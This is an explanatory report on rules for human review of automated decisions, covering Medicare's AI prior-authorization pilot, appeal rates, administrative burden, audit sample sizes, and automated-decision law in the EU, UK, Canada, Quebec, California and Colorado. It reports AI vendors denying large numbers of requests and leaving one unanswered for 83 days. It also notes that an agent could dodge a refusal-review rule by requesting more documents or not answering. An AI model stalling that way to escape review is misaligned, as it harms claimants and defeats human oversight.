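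*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that the companies' pay depends partly on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this safeguard depends on how often patients appeal. In 2022, people appealed 6.4 percent of the prior-authorization denials in traditional Medicare, and 28.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, a company would keep its payment for more than 98 percent of its denials. The 2022 figures cover different services, so WISeR's appeal rate may be higher.

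Medicare also pays the companies less if it scores their decisions as late or inaccurate, but the cut is only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. In September 2026, EFF reported that two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

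*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes a further release of more than 800 pages on 27 October. The release includes letters that Medicare officials sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson reports that the officials questioned backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

EFF opposes the programme's design, and the records don't establish how many of the denials were wrong or whether AI caused the delays. The government launched WISeR six months after announcing it, and one company, Innovaccer, warned that its software wouldn't be ready. Innovaccer planned to approve every request until it was, which at least favoured patients. The officials also deserve credit for questioning the denials by letter within weeks instead of waiting for patients to appeal.

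Senate Democrats tried to end the trial in July 2026 but lost a party-line vote, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

### Who doesn't appeal, and why

Political scientists call the effort of dealing with an organisation's rules "administrative burden". Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who developed the idea, divide it into learning costs (finding out what you can do), compliance costs (forms, documents and waiting) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma). Their work is mostly about government programmes, but an insurer's appeal process imposes the same burdens.

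Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF describes, 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 percent weren't sure and 9 percent thought they didn't. Awareness was higher among people on Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, than among people with HealthCare.gov plans (45 percent versus 34 percent), so it didn't simply rise with income.

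In other surveys, people with low incomes seem less likely to know they can appeal. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-research foundation, reported in 2024 that fewer than half of the people who received a medical bill they thought was wrong had challenged it. Those who hadn't most often said they didn't know they could, especially if they were younger or had low incomes.

Some of the work of appealing is the same whatever the claim is worth, so it deters small claims most. If an appeal takes four hours of phone calls and paperwork and has an 80 percent chance of success, the average gain is $20 an hour on a $100 claim and $800 an hour on a $4,000 one. Someone who must take unpaid leave to make the calls may sensibly give up on the $100. A money-tiered rule leaves these small claims to software, so the people least likely to have a human review their case before the decision also have the least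 to gain from appealing it.

Deadlines and letters also make it harder to reach a human. Michigan's fraud system gave people ten days to respond, and the IRS closed a third of its postal audits of low-income taxpayers without receiving a reply. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues argued in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (2020) that poverty, illness and old age use up the attention and memory that paperwork requires, and a person fighting a medical denial may be poor, ill and old.

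Simpler letters can lead more people to claim a benefit. In a randomised experiment, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS to write again to 35,050 people who appeared to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit but hadn't claimed it after a first letter. Most still didn't claim, but the share who did was about 14 percent when the second letter closely resembled the first and about 23 percent when it was simpler. Stating how much money people might get raised the share further, while messages meant to reduce stigma made no difference. These people were claiming a credit, not contesting a refusal, so the effect on appeals could be smaller.

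Experiments with legal help have had mixed results. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly offered free help from Harvard law students to people with appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer had no clear effect on their chances of winning, and it delayed the decisions. Some people in the comparison group found help elsewhere. Everyone in the study had already looked for help, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on people who would never have appealed, whom an advocate might help most. In a later study of evictions in Massachusetts, about two-thirds of tenants who were offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got only limited help.

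In health care, the patient's advocate is often the treatment provider, who has their own reasons to appeal. Traditional Medicare's 2022 figures fit this pattern. People appealed almost 20 percent of denials for repeated, scheduled ambulance trips, where a denial could cost the operator a long series of payments. They appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for equipment such as wheelchairs and artificial legs, although those appeals succeeded more than twice as often.

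KFF suggests that AI tools could help patients and doctors with appeals. A language model can already draft a letter in a minute, which would greatly reduce the four hours in the example. But it wouldn't help patients who pay the bill without appealing because the insurer's letter looked final.

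## How could the rules be changed, and at what cost?

So few people appeal that a deployer can't rely on complaints to find its agent's mistakes. To protect people in the unreviewed tier, the deployer would have to change the rule. It could rank cases by the harm an error would do to the affected person, stop the agent from refusing anything on its own, audit a random sample of the cases nobody reviews, or add small decisions together before comparing them with the threshold. The deployer would pay for any of these changes, though most of the benefit would go to other people.

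Few published trials have tested these changes with language-model agents, so most of the costs described here come from invented examples. The legal tests mostly apply no matter what kind of software makes the decision.

### Ranking cases by harm

In the section on money thresholds, a deployer reviewed a case when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, where *L* was its own loss. To rank cases by harm, it would replace *L* with *H*, the harm to the affected person. With the same error rate, catch rate and review cost, the threshold is still $200, but it now applies to the customer's potential loss. If a wrongly refused $60 refund leads to a $35 overdraft fee and a $120 charge for late rent, the harm is $215, so a person would review the case.

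American courts weigh similar factors when they decide how carefully a government must act before taking something from a person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City was stopping people's welfare payments before offering them a full hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person would have nothing to live on while waiting for it. The Court also required the city to let recipients argue their case orally, since many couldn't write effectively.

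Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court considered a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after reviewing his file. It weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. These correspond roughly to *H*, *p*, *r* and *c*. The court decided that the government could stop the payments before giving him a hearing, partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need. It also considered medical reports a fairly reliable basis for a decision.

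The court judged the risk of error across cases in general. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped. An agency that assigns one harm score to a whole benefit could make the same mistake of overlooking individual hardship, because some claimants have no savings and others can manage for months.

### Canada's impact levels

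Canada's federal government ranks automated systems by their effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment before using a system. The result determines whether decisions may be automated without human involvement.

| Level | Impact | Typical duration | Who may decide |
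|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a stakes-tiered rule that leaves out the deployer's loss. A department can't put a system in level I just because its mistakes would cause the government little loss. It also can't avoid the directive by having an employee approve the software's output, because the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

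However, the levels apply to systems, not individual cases. A two-week interruption to a benefit counts as short and reversible, so a department might place the system in level II even though some claimants could fall behind on their rent.

Departments also score themselves. If a department reports enough safeguards, it can deduct 15 percent from its raw score. A system with a raw score of 55 out of 100 would be in level III. The deduction would lower its score to about 47, which is in level II, where a person no longer has to make the decision. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the score depends mainly on whether the department has them.

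The main costs are staff time and outside advice. From level II up, a department must get at least one expert to review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The secretariat has since proposed changes in its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so some requirements may differ from the 2023 version described here.

### When a small decision is significant

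European law applies a test of harm to each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions based partly on how significantly they affect the person. Under 2018 guidance from European data-protection authorities, a decision can qualify if it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a long-lasting effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. The Austrian phone-contract case didn't settle how the Article 22 test applies to small sums.

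According to the same guidance, something with little effect on most people may significantly affect a vulnerable adult or a member of a minority group. Its example is a person in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and goes further into debt. By this reasoning, refusing a €60 refund could be significant for one customer and trivial for another, and a fixed money threshold cannot reflect that difference.

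A shop rarely knows which customers a wrong decision would hurt most. It could ask whether a wrong decision would make it hard to pay for rent, food or medicine. But if half of the marketplace's 9,000 customers with small disputes answered yes, the marketplace would have to pay $36,000 for 4,500 more human reviews. Customers would also learn that answering yes gets them a human reviewer. If the marketplace asked for proof, it would impose the same kind of paperwork that stops people from appealing.

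### Letting the agent grant but not refuse

A simpler rule, which needs no measure of harm, would let the agent approve any request below the threshold but require it to send every proposed refusal to a person. California has had a version of this rule for health insurance since January 2025. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, whatever the treatment costs, but insurers can still use software to approve care.

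Suppose the marketplace's agent proposes to refuse 2,000 of its 9,000 small disputes, and 300 of these refusals are wrong. It also wrongly pays 150 customers. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see and never overturn a correct decision.

| Rule for small disputes | Reviews | Cost | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful payments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 300 | 150 |
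| Every refusal reviewed | 2,000 | $16,000 | 60 | 150 |
| Every dispute reviewed | 9,000 | $72,000 | 60 | 30 |

Reviewing only the refusals protects customers as well as full review does, for less than a quarter of the cost. Customers recover $14,400, slightly less than the reviews cost, so giving even slightly more weight to poorer customers' losses would justify the expense. The marketplace would still resist, because it pays for both the reviews and the refunds.

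The marketplace could save money by automatically paying any claim worth less than the $8 it costs to review one. Honest customers with tiny claims would benefit, but so would anyone who discovered the limit and made many false claims. The marketplace could respond by limiting how often it automatically pays the same person.

The agent could also avoid refusing by asking for one more document, or by not answering. The rule therefore needs a broad definition of an adverse decision. Colorado's new law on automated decisions is a good starting point. Its definition of an adverse outcome includes denying something, ending or materially reducing access to it, or offering it on materially worse terms (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A deployer could add a time limit, so that a claim still unpaid after ten days goes to a person.

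Customers whose claims the agent approves wait no longer than before. The 2,000 reviews take 500 hours at 15 minutes each, so customers whose claims it proposes to refuse may wait days or weeks. If someone already receives a benefit, the agency could follow *Goldberg* and keep paying it until a person decides the case. The agency would make some overpayments, but nobody would lose income because of a backlog.

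Rubber-stamping is a more serious problem. In this example, 85 percent of the refusals are correct, so a reviewer who agrees with all of them will usually be right. The marketplace spends $67 for each error it corrects if reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, but $533 if they catch only 10 percent. A deployer could measure its reviewers' catch rate by secretly adding refusals it knows are wrong.

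The rule also doesn't work when people compete for a fixed number of places. Every job offer or social-housing allocation means a refusal for somebody else, so an agent allowed only to approve applications would still decide who misses out.

### Auditing the unreviewed tier

Random checks of the unreviewed cases, suggested in earlier sections, can reveal a gap between groups only if the sample includes enough cases from each group.

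Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two groups' error rates and *p̄* their average. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5 percent (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists (the power). For error rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025, or 435 cases after rounding up.

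| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Reviewing 435 cases from each of two groups would cost $13,920 if a thorough review costs $16. Suppose the marketplace's small disputes are split evenly between a group with a 5 percent error rate and one with a 10 percent error rate. The second group suffers 225 more errors, which cost its members $13,500. If the marketplace could fix the fault, the savings to those members would nearly cover the cost of the first audit. Sometimes the fault can't be fixed, as with lenders whose credit scores are unreliable for people with little credit history.

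The sample must also be drawn separately for each group. If a group makes up 5 percent of cases, a simple random sample needs about 8,700 cases to include 435 of its members. A small company may not have that many cases in a year, so it would have to combine several years or share results with similar firms. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. In ten independent comparisons at 5 percent significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent.

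Some groups are hard to identify. A shop won't know which customers are poor, though it can compare customers by language or type of complaint. A benefits agency can compare people with regular earnings to those with irregular earnings.

Even a large audit can miss a disparity if the auditors overlook the same things the agent does. Suppose the agent gets 5 percent of ordinary claims and 10 percent of irregular ones wrong, and auditors catch 80 percent of the errors on ordinary claims but only 40 percent of those on irregular claims. They will find an error rate of 4 percent in both groups. Auditors therefore need evidence beyond the agent's file, such as a phone call to the claimant.

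How the results of checks are used also matters. US states already check random samples of food-benefit cases, including refusals and terminations, but wrongful refusals don't count towards the error rates that cost a state money.

### Adding up small decisions

A deployer could also compare the threshold with a running total for each person. In the earlier example of 450 people who wrongly lose a $60 travel allowance every month, each person's fourth refusal would bring their total to $240, so a human would review that refusal before it took effect.

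If reviewers corrected 80 percent of these records, 360 people would keep a total of $194,400 over the rest of the year. They would get another $64,800 if the agency repaid the first three months. If the agency also correctly refused 1,000 other people every month, it would have to review 1,450 cases at a cost of $11,600, which is still small compared with the gain.

A running total doesn't help when one fault causes small losses for many people, so the deployer would need to treat the fault, or the change that caused it, as a single decision. If new instructions for an agent would reduce 100,000 payments by $5 each, they amount to a $500,000 decision, and a lawyer or a senior official should check them first. The deployer could also group refusals by reason and send each group to a specialist once it reached a certain size.

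These checks would delay updates, including ones that fix mistakes. Grouping by reason is imperfect because an agent's stated reason may not be what produced its decision. A running total requires the deployer to keep records of the refusals each person receives. Sharing those records among deployers would reveal people whom several of them had wrongly refused, but it would also seriously threaten privacy, and lenders or landlords might use the records to reject the same people again.

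### Should welfare agencies use risk tiers at all?

Carney, an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney, would abandon tiers in welfare, where he argues that risk-based distinctions have "no appeal at all". He is criticizing regulation that gives people weaker protection when an automated system seems less risky, but much of his argument also applies to rules for individual cases.

His main example is apportionment, where errors that looked low-risk in any single fortnight added up to harm on a huge scale. He also objects that ranking risks involves a potentially "elitist calculus", because officials must decide how much money matters to people much poorer than themselves. He cites 1966 work by the sociologist W. G. Runciman to support the view that an accusation of wrongdoing, or any debt at all, may hurt people on the economic margins more deeply.

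Carney would instead regulate according to harm, and give a regulator the power to enforce the rules. He draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Sylvia Lu that combines impact assessments, individual remedies and full disclosure. The harms he has in mind include lost money, loss of control and the time people spend dealing with online systems. He thinks public consultation could realistically begin only after launch, with the system running as a trial, because governments don't publicise large savings measures in advance. The finance department would have to accept that the predicted savings might shrink.

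Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, comes close to the opposite position. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four reasons for giving people a right to a human decision:

- people might be more accurate overall
- individuals have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons
- machines might not consider each case individually or explain themselves
- automated decisions might have wider effects on society, such as shifting power

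He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines away from moral judgements and from cases where there is nothing suitable to predict. His argument concerns machine learning used by governments, not companies' refund agents.

One of his examples shows how preferring human judgment to automation can do harm. In 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who made the choices instead found far fewer. But he also describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because of a faulty automated background check. An employee who took the trouble to investigate discovered the mistake.

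Huq is right that a person's involvement has no value if it makes decisions worse. His proposed right would also cover even the smallest claim, since it doesn't depend on the stakes. But Taylor couldn't have known whether the system was well calibrated for people like her unless somebody audited it. Even a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes, so she would still have needed a person to correct the one in her case. Calibration also wouldn't have fixed apportionment, where software and staff consistently applied the wrong legal test.

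Carney's apportionment example is a strong argument against ranking each fortnight separately, but a weaker one against ranking at all, because an agency that counted the whole error together would have ranked it at the top. An agency with few reviewers must also choose which cases they review, and a harm-based approach would still have to compare harms. Abandoning tiers entirely might send automatic benefit renewals back to caseworkers, which would hurt the people Carney wants to protect.

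His objection to officials judging what small sums mean to poor people is harder to answer. In welfare, it supports letting software approve claims but having a person review every refusal, reduction and debt, whatever the amount. That would be expensive for an agency with hundreds of thousands of doubtful cases, but the agency could reduce the cost by dropping cases it couldn't prove. Australia could have done this instead of averaging incomes.

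### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which is in force, allows significant decisions by software alone only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own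 position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" uses, which include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Even then, the act will require human oversight of these systems but not a human decision in every case.

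The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules in February 2026. Software may now make most significant decisions alone, as long as people can find out about the decision, respond to it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, and these limits could matter for disability benefits.

Quebec gives people more rights over small decisions than any of these places does. Since September 2023, its private-sector privacy law has covered every decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information, however small. The company must tell the person that the decision was automated, explain it on request and let them put their case to an employee who can review it. If an agent decides a $40 refund claim, the customer has the same rights as for a $4,000 claim.

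| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Would it cover a small refund refused by an agent? | Would it cover a benefit stopped by an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Only if the effect on the person is significant | Yes |
| EU, AI Act high-risk duties | No, from December 2027 | No | Probably |
| UK data-protection law | Yes | Only if the effect on the person is significant | Yes |
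| Canada, federal directive | Yes | No, federal departments only | Yes, but only levels III and IV need a human decision |
| Quebec, private-sector privacy law | Yes | Yes | No, a separate law covers public bodies |
| California, automated-decision rules | No, from January 2027 | No | No |
| Colorado, automated-decision law | No, from January 2027 | No | Yes |

None of these rules forbids a deployer from sorting cases by how much money is at stake. They cover some decisions that a money threshold would leave to software, but most help only after the decision, when the affected person asks.

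Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state replaced it in May and that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new version. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It covers lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance and essential public services, but not ordinary purchases.

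California's rules cover fewer areas and apply only to businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data, but they contain a useful definition of human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the reviewer must understand the software's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Signing a batch of refusals unread would fail this test. A business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person, with exceptions, including for some hiring tools.

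In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado to wait at least twelve months after it publishes its final rules. He objects that the state hasn't estimated the cost of compliance. This is a fair complaint, because the cost of human review depends heavily on how many decisions need it. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. As an alternative to a general delay, the chamber suggests introducing the most important duties first, such as meaningful human review.
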